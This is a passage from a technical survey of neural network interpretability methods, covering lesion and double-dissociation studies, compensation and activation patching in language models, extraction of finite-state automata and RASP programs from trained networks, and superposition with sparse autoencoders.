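If Dawson and Piercey's effects had held up, they would have shown that a band's label does not predict how the rest of the network uses the band. That would be a good reason to deny that the network uses the band as a symbol for a connective, though the band would still carry information about the connective. But needing a second unit is not by itself a reason to deny that the band is a symbol. A conventional program that stores a family's number as two digits also gives wrong answers if it loses one of them, and the remaining digit is still a symbol.

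Berkeley's replication removes an objection but adds no support for the original claim. The evidence that the bands are symbols is still that researchers could label them. A lesion with no selective effect does not show that the network uses those labels.

Lesioning a unit by setting it to 0 is common, but it is an awkward way to test bands. In Berkeley's network, the "or" band of hidden unit 8 was close to 0, so fixing the unit at 0 would put it in or very near that band for every argument. If the bands work as symbols, the network should still handle "or" arguments correctly and should tend to treat the others as if they contained "or". The kind of error would therefore be more informative than the number of errors.

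Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained new networks on the same logic problems and compared the effect of removing each hidden unit with what its activations distinguished. Three of the nine units in their network of value units show the range of results. The table gives the number of errors after each lesion, out of 192 arguments for each connective:

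| Unit removed | "or" | "if ... then" | "not both ... and" | Connectives the unit was tuned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | 0 | 192 | 0 | "if ... then" and "not both ... and" |
| H6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "not both ... and" |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

H5 was tuned to both "if ... then" and "not both ... and", but a researcher looking only at the errors would conclude that it handled the first and had nothing to do with the second. H6 may have been enough for "not both ... and" without H5, although H5 was clearly not enough without H6. Medler and colleagues removed only one unit at a time, so they did not test how the two interact. They also used a threshold to force each output into a definite answer, so their counts depend on a cutoff too. In general, removing units with interpretable activations did cause specific errors, but the errors did not match the activations one to one.

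### Double dissociation without separate modules

H5 and H6 also form a double dissociation, since each lesion destroyed an ability that the other spared. Such a result does not show that a system has a separate module for each ability, though neuropsychologists have often taken it to. For example, a digital clock forms each digit from the same set of seven bars. If the top right bar breaks, the display can still form a 5 but not a 2, and if the top left bar breaks, the reverse is true. Yet no part of the display is a module for either digit, and the top right bar does not represent 2.

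The bars are at least separate parts. Chater and Ganis (1991) argued that even when a system does have modules, the usual interpretation of a double dissociation may be entirely misleading about what those modules are.

David Plaut made the argument with the reading network from the previous section, in which damage to two different paths had, on average, opposite effects on concrete and abstract words. His *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined the individual lesions behind these averages. Lesions of the same severity in the same place had varied effects, and damage to either path could produce either deficit. Each lesion corresponds to one patient, so two patients with opposite deficits might have the same kind of damage in the same place. Plaut therefore warned against drawing conclusions from single cases.

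Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether this would happen in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and stopped when performance was about equally good for both. They then made ten copies of each network and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections, chosen at random. Removing connections from letters to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the meaning units impaired performance on concrete words.

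This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of words as a deficit for one of them, and random damage will leave some networks worse at one kind and some worse at the other. They also measured errors by the Euclidean distance between the network's output and the correct meaning pattern, and concrete words tend to have more features. If damage turned every meaning unit off, the output would be 4.2 from the target for a word with 18 features, but only 2.2 for a word with 5. Some of the greater impairment for concrete words may therefore come from the measure.

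Bullinaria and Nick Chater had drawn a different conclusion from Plaut's in 1995. They found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks got larger, with regular items surviving damage better than exceptions. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains the effect of size by how much each hidden unit contributes to an output unit's total input:

contribution ratio = *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ / Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *a*ₖ

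Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of hidden unit *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight to output unit *i*. If three units contribute 5, −4 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the first unit's ratio to the total is 3.3. Removing that unit changes the total to −3.5 and reverses the output, so each unit is in effect a module. In one task, networks with 30 hidden units had many ratios well above 1, while networks with 100 had very few. Bullinaria found that avoiding such effects could require tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for a task.

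Medler and colleagues also used a task from Bullinaria and Chater's study, in which the network copies a string of eight digits but flips the last three if the first four are all 0 or all 1. Their networks had 16 hidden units. On average, about five of the 16 possible lesions affected the exceptions more and about four affected the regular items more. These are real double dissociations, but Bullinaria would expect them in a network of that size.

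Bullinaria thought the disagreement over Plaut's result was mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections in the reading network differ in how much they contribute to reading each kind of word, and whether that makes them modules depends on the definition. He suggested avoiding the word.

Bullinaria later produced a double dissociation in a large, fully distributed network. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 exceptions, and varied how often the exceptions appeared. Regularity and frequency both protect an item from damage, but their protection changes at different rates as the damage increases. When exceptions appeared about 30 times as often as regular items, removing a few hidden units mainly affected the regular items, and removing many mainly affected the exceptions. To get a full crossover, in which each damaged network did better than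 the other on one kind of item, he also had to compare removing hidden units with removing connections. This needs a careful balance, but irregular words in real languages tend to be common, because rare ones become regular or fall out of use.

Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot, in general, reliably reveal the structure of a cognitive system, and that researchers need to judge each case alongside other evidence. In an artificial network, that evidence can include the activations and weights.

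### Training details that reverse a deficit

Guest, Caso and Cooper's 2020 study found that severing connections and adding noise to weights could affect different categories, depending on the training items. They also rebuilt a network from 2000 that Lorraine Tyler and colleagues had used to study knowledge of living things and man-made objects. As they severed more connections, the network at first lost the distinctive features of man-made objects faster than those of animals, but under severe damage it lost those of animals faster. This reversal depended on a small detail, the range of the network's random weights before training. It occurred when the weights were between −0.01 and 0.01, but not when they were between −0.1 and 0.1. Tyler's group had not reported the range they used.

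Guest and colleagues then trained a similar network on a larger set of items, with 300 copies for each of two versions of the set. Adding noise impaired the identification of living things more than that of man-made objects, and severing connections did the reverse. The network had no attractors, so attractors could not explain the difference. In another model, they scrambled the items' features so that animals no longer resembled one another but still had more features than man-made objects. Severing connections still impaired the identification of animals less, which suggests that the number of features was largely responsible.

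The most extreme lesion severed every connection in the rebuilt network but left the units' thresholds intact. The network then gave the same response to every input. That response was a living thing because training had set the thresholds to reflect how common each feature was. The network was therefore right about one of the eight living things and none of the man-made objects. Judged by the score alone, knowledge of living things seems slightly better preserved, although no information about the input could reach the output.

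### Compensation by later layers

In the example with two dog units, the second unit behaves the same after the first is removed. In a large model, the remaining parts can change their activity in response to damage, which makes the lost part look even less important.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that several attention heads, which move information between words, copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

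Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a more general version of the effect in 2023, in a DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights. After they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the model's confidence in its leading answer, reduced it less. The model's training had not included switching off units at random, which some training methods do and which could have prepared it for damage.

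Some of this compensation also comes from rescaling. Language models usually rescale their activity before the final step so that its overall size stays about the same. Suppose the activity has a component of 4 in the direction of the right answer and 3 at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so after rescaling, the answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. If a lesion removes 2 from the first component and 1 from the second, 2 and 2 remain. Dividing by the old length would give a score of 0.4, but the model divides by the new length, 2.8, so the score falls only to 0.71. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda estimated in 2024 that rescaling could make up for as much as 30% of the direct effect of losing an attention head. They found that the overall compensation was imperfect and varied a lot between inputs.

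A researcher can separate the two effects by holding the later layers at their original activations, which gives the part's direct effect on the output. If this effect is −2 and the total effect with the later layers running freely is −0.5, those layers have made up 1.5. But the direct effect leaves out everything the later layers normally do with the part's signal.

### States the network never meets

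Compensation can hide a part's importance, but a lesion can also exaggerate it by putting the network in a state that never occurs normally. Suppose hidden unit A has an activation of 0.9 for singular nouns and 0.1 for plural ones, and unit B does the reverse. A later unit adds the two and is on if the total is above 0.8. In the intact network the total is always 1.0, so the later unit is always on and does not distinguish singular from plural.

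If an experimenter sets A to 0, the total for singular nouns falls to 0.1 and the later unit turns off. Setting A to its average of 0.5 gives a total of 0.6, which also turns the unit off. If the rest of the network relies on this unit being on, the network will fail on singular nouns. The experimenter may conclude that the later unit needs A's information about number, when it only needs a constant total.

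Replacing a part's activation with its average can do more harm than setting it to 0. Ari Morcos and colleagues compared the two in image-recognition networks in 2018 and found that setting units to 0 was significantly less damaging. In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed searching for the constant that does the least harm. Any remaining harm is then not due to a badly chosen constant, though even the best constant may never occur together with the other units' activations.

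### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues mainly asked whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network needs most. They scored each unit's selectivity with the common index that compares average activations, then removed units and measured the loss of accuracy. Selectivity predicted this loss poorly. Units with no obvious preference mattered about as much as those that looked like detectors for a particular category.

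Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied later that year that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common categories, removing a unit that is essential for just one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In their experiments, removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but caused substantial losses in particular categories. Selectivity predicted those losses well, though it again failed to predict the overall loss.

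In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks with a penalty or a reward for selectivity. In one network they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and in another, reducing it raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks therefore don't need highly selective units to do well. But a network trained under a penalty may learn a different solution, so these results don't show that ordinary networks make no use of their selective units.

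The relationship between how much a unit's activation varies and how much damage its removal causes depends on the type of unit. In Medler and colleagues' network of value units for logic problems, removing units whose activations varied more caused more errors, and this variation accounted for 81% of the differences in errors. In a network trained on the same problems but built from units with S-shaped activation functions, it accounted for only 13%, which was not statistically significant. The comparison used only one network of each type, each with nine hidden units.

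In 2025 researchers identified the 1% of units in language models whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to lists of invented words. Disabling these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of random units did not. Units selected in a similar way for reasoning and for social understanding were important in some models but not in others.

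A unit's selectivity describes what activates it, while its importance depends on how it affects the output. In *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) note that most methods look for correlations with hidden activity. They instead analyse the units' contributions to the output.

### Swapping in activity from another input

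The most widely used remedy for these problems is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the one it has for a different input. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect and have different correct answers, such as a sentence beginning "The key" and one beginning "The keys". After recording the activations for both, the researcher runs the first input again with one part set to its value from the second. If *s* measures how strongly the model prefers the second input's answer, then

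patching effect = (*s* with the patch − *s* for the first input) / (*s* for the second input − *s* for the first input)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model answered as if it had received the second input. Unlike a lesion, a patch can produce the specific wrong answer we would expect if the part represents what we think it does, such as "are" after "The key". The replacement value is also one that the unit takes in normal operation.

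Patching in both directions resolves the example of the two dog units, which send 0.8 each for pictures with a dog and nothing for other pictures:

| Output threshold | One unit patched to "no dog", picture with a dog | One unit patched to "dog", picture without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Output stays on | Output comes on |
| 1.0 | Output goes off | Output stays off |

With the lower threshold, either unit alone can turn the output on, so neither is necessary. With the higher threshold, the output turns on only when both units are active. A researcher who only removed single units, or only activated them, would find no effect in one of the two networks and might wrongly dismiss its units.

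Patching a single unit can still create an abnormal state. In the example of units A and B, replacing A's value for a singular noun with its value for a plural one lowers the total to 0.2, and the later unit turns off. Patching A and B together keeps the total at 1.0, which correctly shows that number does not affect the later unit. Patching along a chosen direction in activation space has a related problem, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. The direction may have one component that tracks the property but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch then changes the answer through a route the model does not ordinarily use.

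Changing several units at once helps with both redundancy and abnormal states, but choosing the group is difficult. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 large contain 184,320 units, which form about 17 billion pairs. In 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues combined group damage with patching in six large models, but they chose each group by estimating every unit's importance separately, from the effect of a small change in its activation. In the example with two dog units and a threshold of 0.7, a small change in either unit has no effect, so this method would score both at zero and leave them out of the group.

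Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for units in GPT-2 large involved in concepts such as hate speech. They averaged the model's last-layer activity over 2,000 hateful comments and fed the result back into the model as if it were a word. They then set one unit at a time to 0 and measured the change in the probabilities of a list of hate-related words. This needs only one run per unit, instead of one per unit for every comment. They also sorted the units into clusters with similar activations and disabled the whole cluster with the highest average score.

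Their method is fast but has several of the weaknesses described above. The model would never receive the averaged activity as an input in normal use. To score a unit, they send its layer's output straight to the final step that predicts words. This skips the later layers, so it excludes any compensation by them as well as everything else they do. Units with similar activations may also not be the ones that can replace one another. For hate speech, they tested the effect of disabling the top ten units on only ten sentences.

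Another way to choose a group is to search for a set of components that can reproduce a behaviour while the rest receive values from other inputs. Because the search tests components together, it can account for how they interact. In a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, these searches were among the best methods for locating the components behind a behaviour, along with methods that estimate the effect of patching each component.

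## Turning hidden states into rules and state machines

A cluster analysis shows which hidden states are alike, but not how the network moves between them. If the network reads its input one symbol at a time, a researcher can also record which cluster it moves to after each symbol. These transitions define a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. The automaton can process new strings without the network, so researchers can compare its answers with the network's.

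### Extracting a machine step by step

The method was designed for recurrent networks, such as Elman's word predictor, which carry their hidden activations from one step to the next. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, run strings through it and record the hidden activations after each symbol.
2. Divide activation space into regions, either by clustering or by cutting each unit's range into equal parts.
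3. Treat each region as a state, and label it with the answer the network gives there.
4. For each region and input symbol, note which region the network enters next.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same answers for every possible continuation.

A small change to the OR/AND network for exclusive-or lets it track whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of ones. Both hidden units start at 0, and at each step they receive the same total:

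total = previous OR − previous AND + current digit

OR comes on if the total exceeds 0.5, and AND if it exceeds 1.5. The network answers "odd" if OR − AND is above 0.5. It only ever enters three hidden states:

| Hidden state (OR, AND) | Answer | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

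The first and last rows have the same answer and the same next states, so minimising merges them. This leaves a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The minimised machine is easier to read but describes the network less closely, because the network has two different hidden states for "even".

A trained network would have smooth activations, for example

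activation = 1 / (1 + exp[−4(total − threshold)])

With this function, the network's memory gradually fades. After a single 1, OR − AND is 0.76. It falls to 0.51 after seven zeros and 0.49 after eight, so the network then wrongly outputs "even". Suppose a researcher cuts each unit's range at 0.5 and follows just one example from each region. The hidden state is (0.88, 0.12) after the 1 and (0.74, 0.05) after the first zero. Both are in the region with OR on and AND off, so the researcher records that a 0 leaves the state unchanged. The other transitions also match the table, so the extracted machine is right for strings of any length, unlike the network. If the researcher instead cuts each range into 100 parts, the hidden states after the 1 and each of the eight zeros fall in nine different regions, and the machine can reproduce the network's mistake.

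### Early results with small grammars

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. Each of the grammar's five letters appears in two places and can be followed by different letters in each, so the network cannot predict the next letter from the current one alone. They trained it on 60,000 strings averaging seven letters, then tested it on 70,000 random strings. It accepted all the grammatical strings, which made up 0.3% of the test set, and rejected the rest. It also made correct predictions throughout strings of more than 100 letters.

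The hidden states clustered according to the nodes of the grammar, which are the states of the automaton that defines it. Within each cluster they were arranged by the letters that had led to the node, whereas an automaton keeps no record of how it reached a state. These small differences can affect the network's predictions. Cleeremans and colleagues trained another network, with 15 hidden units, on strings of at most eight letters. After "TSSXXV" it correctly allowed either "V" or "P". After "TSSSXXV", which left room for only one more letter, it allowed only "V", a distinction that a machine with one state per node could not make.

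They also found that a network with more hidden units than it needed could behave perfectly without forming clusters that matched the nodes. In that case, the automaton correctly described what the network did, but not how its hidden states were organised.

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, carried out the full extraction procedure on a grammar they had not looked at. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, and they trained networks with six or ten hidden units to tell which strings of 0s and 1s it accepted. Three of the four training runs succeeded. They then divided each hidden unit's range into *q* equal parts, which gives

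number of regions = *q*ᴺ

for *N* hidden units. With ten units, there are 1,024 regions if *q* is 2 and over a million if *q* is 4, though a network usually visits far fewer.

After minimisation, one ten-unit network with *q* = 2 and the six-unit network with *q* = 2, 3 and 4 all gave the same ten-state machine. Other settings gave different machines, usually with more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the ten-state machine because it was small and appeared most often, and it turned out to be the original automaton. The networks usually made mistakes on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 digits, while the extracted machine made none.

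Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed such mistakes on long strings to unstable internal states, like the fading difference in the odd-even network. Assigning each state to a region removes the drift. But whenever the extracted machine is right and the network is wrong, the machine has also failed to describe the network. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement with the network separately from accuracy on the task:

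agreement = strings on which machine and network give the same answer / strings tested

The test strings should be new, and they should include enough strings that the network accepts and enough that it rejects. On the random strings that Cleeremans' team used, a machine that rejected everything would have agreed with the network 99.7% of the time.

### Rules from feedforward networks

A feedforward network processes each input in a single pass, so it has no transitions to tabulate. Researchers extract if-then rules from it instead. They can look for the combinations of inputs that turn each unit on. For example, a unit with a threshold of 3 and a weight of 2 from each of three on/off inputs comes on when at least two of them are on. Thirty such inputs have over a billion combinations, so in 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik grouped similar weights to find rules of this "at least M of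 N" form without listing every case.

Another approach is to fit a decision tree, or another readable model, to the network's answers. The tree may agree closely with the network on new inputs, but it doesn't describe the hidden units. Berkeley's group assembled its rule for the logic network from bands in the hidden units' activations, so the rule was a stronger claim about how the network worked.

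### Several machines from one network

Giles and colleagues had obtained different machines from the same network by changing *q*. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) argues that this problem is fundamental. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups states that are close together, but nearby states may lead to very different outputs on later inputs.

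Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three state units that outputs A or B. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. By the seventh step some points produced A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread across the full range of states the network visits. A researcher who extracts a machine from this network will eventually find that the same input leads from one region to several others, however small the regions are. The machine then appears to choose at random, although the network is deterministic.

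His other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The result is alternating runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. For a collection of wheels turning at different speeds, these runs form a language that no finite-state automaton can recognise, because it would have to count any number of r's to check the l's. The language needs a context-free grammar, the next level up in the standard hierarchy. If the observer divides the circle into three zones, the language needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concluded that a network is equivalent to a finite-state automaton only because of the researcher's bias.

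The wheel example is a weaker objection than it looks. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run with two zones and seven with three, so unlimited counting appears only when many wheels are pooled. A wheel also has no output, whereas a network's output units respond alike to some hidden states and differently to others, which limits the observer's freedom in grouping them. The demonstration with nearby points is harder to answer, but it applies only to networks that amplify small differences.

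*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) raises the separate problem that recurrent networks, too, can have clusters before any training. In a typical recurrent network with random weights, each input symbol maps the whole activation space into a smaller region. If these regions don't overlap, the region containing the hidden state reveals the last symbol, and the state's position within that region reveals the symbol before it. In the grammar used by Cleeremans' team, the last two letters always determine the current node. Kolen ran the grammar's strings of up to eight letters through a random network with two state units, and the hidden states clustered according to the most recent letters. Training might then only need to attach the right outputs to existing clusters.

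This undermines the claim that clusters alone show that the network has learned a state machine. But training also appears to have changed the clusters. An untrained network's clusters separate states by the last letter read, whereas in the trained network of Cleeremans and colleagues, states reached by different letters were in the same cluster if they belonged to the same node.

Some networks also avoid the problem of diverging states. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that with long enough training, networks can become true finite-state automata because their states settle into attractors. Changing the 4 in the odd-even network's activation function to 10 produces this effect. After a 1, OR − AND then stays at about 0.99 however many zeros follow. In 1996 Mike Casey proved that if a recurrent network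 robustly learns a language that a finite-state automaton can recognise, its states must be organised to correspond to that automaton.

Das and Mozer built clustering into training, assuming that the network's true states were discrete and only blurred by noise. Any discrete states in such a network therefore result partly from that design. Kolen did not object to extraction when the aim was only to obtain a useful machine and discard the network.

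### Splitting states only when answers differ

Researchers can also avoid choosing the regions in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which it fails.

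A trained network can classify particular strings, but checking a whole automaton against it is much harder. Weiss and colleagues compared each automaton proposed by L\* with a second machine, built by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. Suppose "1" and "11" both lead to that region, but L\* has put them in different states. The L\* automaton must then classify the two strings differently when some ending is added to both. The program runs both extended strings through the network. If the network and the automaton classify either one differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also distinguishes the two extended strings, and the program splits the region to separate the hidden states of "1" and "11".

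Every split therefore rests on strings that the network classifies differently, which brings the method close to the definition of a state that Kolen said earlier methods had neglected. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test grammars in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also tested it on random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet. The extracted machines matched the networks on an average of at least 99.8% of new random strings at each length tested, up to 1,000 letters. On the same networks, dividing each unit's range in two often produced machines with over 60,000 states, which still lacked the transitions needed to process most 1,000-letter strings.

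The method was less successful when a network had not learned its task properly. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search soon showed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the program had still not produced a good automaton for this network, and a 134-state attempt was barely better than guessing on the training strings. For another network, trained on balanced parentheses, each new automaton handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. No finite-state automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so any extracted machine could only be an approximation.

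The final automaton is not guaranteed to match the network on every string. It describes the network's behaviour more directly than its representations, because L\* learns only from the network's answers and uses the hidden states only to find counterexamples. If a network spread the path to each node across many hidden states but gave the same answers, an ideal run of L\* would still return the same minimal machine.

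### Extraction from current models

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) returned to clustering and applied it to real words. A transducer is an automaton that also produces output as it reads, for example reading a noun and producing its plural. They trained simple recurrent networks, clustered the hidden states, and split any cluster from which the same input led to conflicting outputs or next states.

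For inflecting words, the extracted transducers were often nearly as accurate as ones that linguistics students had written by hand. In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, both were right for 86.5% of new examples, although the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. Predicting pronunciation was much harder, with accuracy ranging from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. A letter's sound can depend on the letter after it, as with the "c" in "cat" and "cent", but the network read from left to right and had to output a sound before it reached the next letter.

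Ginn and colleagues were trying to build accurate transducers, not to explain ordinary networks. They scored the transducers against the correct answers rather than the network's outputs, and added a training penalty to encourage states that settle like those of an automaton. Their success shows that clustering can yield useful rules for real language, but it is weaker evidence that networks form automaton-like states without such a penalty.

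Some networks cannot learn the state machine at all. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) tested Mamba, a modern recurrent design, on automata whose states form mathematical groups. Mamba struggled to track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, a group that cannot be broken down into simple repeating counters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses similar algebra to grade tasks, from retrieving values that never change to tracking any finite system. Tracking odd and even needs only a two-position counter, so success at it is weak evidence that a network can do the harder tasks.

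Transformers have no single set of states to divide into regions, because they look back at all the earlier symbols within reach instead of carrying forward a hidden state of fixed size. One solution is to use only the model's behaviour. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that treats a transformer as a black box and approximates its steps with a finite-state automaton. Ginn and colleagues say such attempts have had mixed success. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) starts from a known state machine instead. It gives a language model a sequence of chess moves and checks whether the model's next moves are legal, which tests whether the model keeps track of the board but not how.

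Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs instead of automata. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions, combining information from them and transforming the result. They translated each trained transformer into an equivalent program, treating its rescaling steps as linear, then removed parts or replaced them with simpler ones as long as the program still gave nearly the same answers. For finding the most common letter in a string, the translation of a one-layer transformer had 56 lines and that of a four-layer transformer had 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three-line procedure, which counts the letters and outputs the one with the highest count.

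An extraction counted as successful if the program matched all of the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The transformers had trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and were compared with the programs on inputs of up to 150. Extraction succeeded for nine of the 14 formal languages on which the transformers could handle longer inputs than in training, and for none of the three on which they could not. The contrast was the same for a set of algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting. Huang and colleagues suggest that transformers that fail on longer inputs rely on more tangled methods, for which no short program exists. But extraction can also fail for technical reasons. It worked for brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep. It failed for those nested up to three deep because the linear version of the rescaling steps did not work for that transformer.

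In the program for brackets nested up to four deep, the transformer calculates the shares of opening and closing brackets among the symbols so far and uses the difference to decide which symbols may come next. An automaton for the same task needs only one state for each depth from zero to four, plus one for invalid strings. An automaton extracted from the transformer's answers could predict them perfectly but would misdescribe how the transformer computes them.

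Huang and colleagues tested each removal by intervening on the transformer, so their programs are better evidence of how it works than a table of clusters would be. The program still depends partly on the researcher's choices, since a stronger preference for short programs can produce a different one. Training from a different random start can also change the program, though in practice the programs were often similar. For copying strings in which no pair of letters repeats, the method found two programs that work in different ways.

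All these transformers were small, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. They expect that one might describe parts of it, because language models are known to contain a mechanism like the one in the program for copying strings without repeated letters. This mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it.

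## Decomposing activity into sparse features in large models

The older methods of interpretation are also harder to apply to large language models. Many units in these models have mixed responses, and clustering puts each activation profile in only one group. But a word may be a plural noun, in a French sentence and inside a quotation at once, and there are far too many such combinations to give each its own cluster. Researchers have therefore turned to feature directions, several of which can be active together.

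### Storing more features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a layer's activation profile is a sum:

activation profile = Σ (value of feature × direction of feature)

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120° apart. To read a colour, a later unit multiplies the profile by that colour's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs 0.

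| Colours present | Profile | Totals (red, green, blue) | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour is recovered exactly. Two equally strong colours are each recovered at half strength, and three equally strong colours cancel out. If red has a value of 1 and green 0.5, the reading for green falls to 0. The scheme therefore works only if colours rarely occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of cases. Neither unit represents a single colour, so studying the units separately would reveal mixed responses.

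Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two units and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature with a value of 1 causes false readings of 0.31 for its neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the false ones but also lowers the true one to 0.69. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

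The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

Superposition is not the only cause of mixed responses. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found mixed units. They explain this with an example of a single on/off unit and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the unit comes on for one context, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is 0.82. If it comes on for two, the error is 0.69, so training favours the mixed unit.

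### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set, called a dictionary. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the model, run a large amount of text through it, and record the activation profile **x** at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. The encoder calculates a value for each feature: *f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ).
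3. The decoder adds up the feature directions **d**ᵢ, weighted by these values: **x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ.
4. Training adjusts **e**, *b*, **d** and **c** to minimise the loss, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, with every direction **d**ᵢ kept at length 1.
5. The researcher labels the features and tests the labels.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The penalty is needed because more than one combination of colours can reconstruct the same profile exactly. For example, the profile (1, 0) equals red at 1, but it also equals red at 1.5 plus green and blue at 0.5 each. The values add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first.

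The penalty also makes the values too small. If red is the only active feature, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder would output 0.9 instead of 1. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest values for each token.

If *k* is 1 and the active feature always has a value of 1, the method is a form of clustering that replaces each profile with one point from a fixed set. Allowing several features to be active at once restores the advantage of a distributed code, since 20 features with three active at a time can form 1,140 combinations.

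To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write a description. They can then check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. To test whether the model uses the feature, they change its value from *f*ᵢ to *f*ᵢ′:

**x**′ = **x** + (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ) **d**ᵢ

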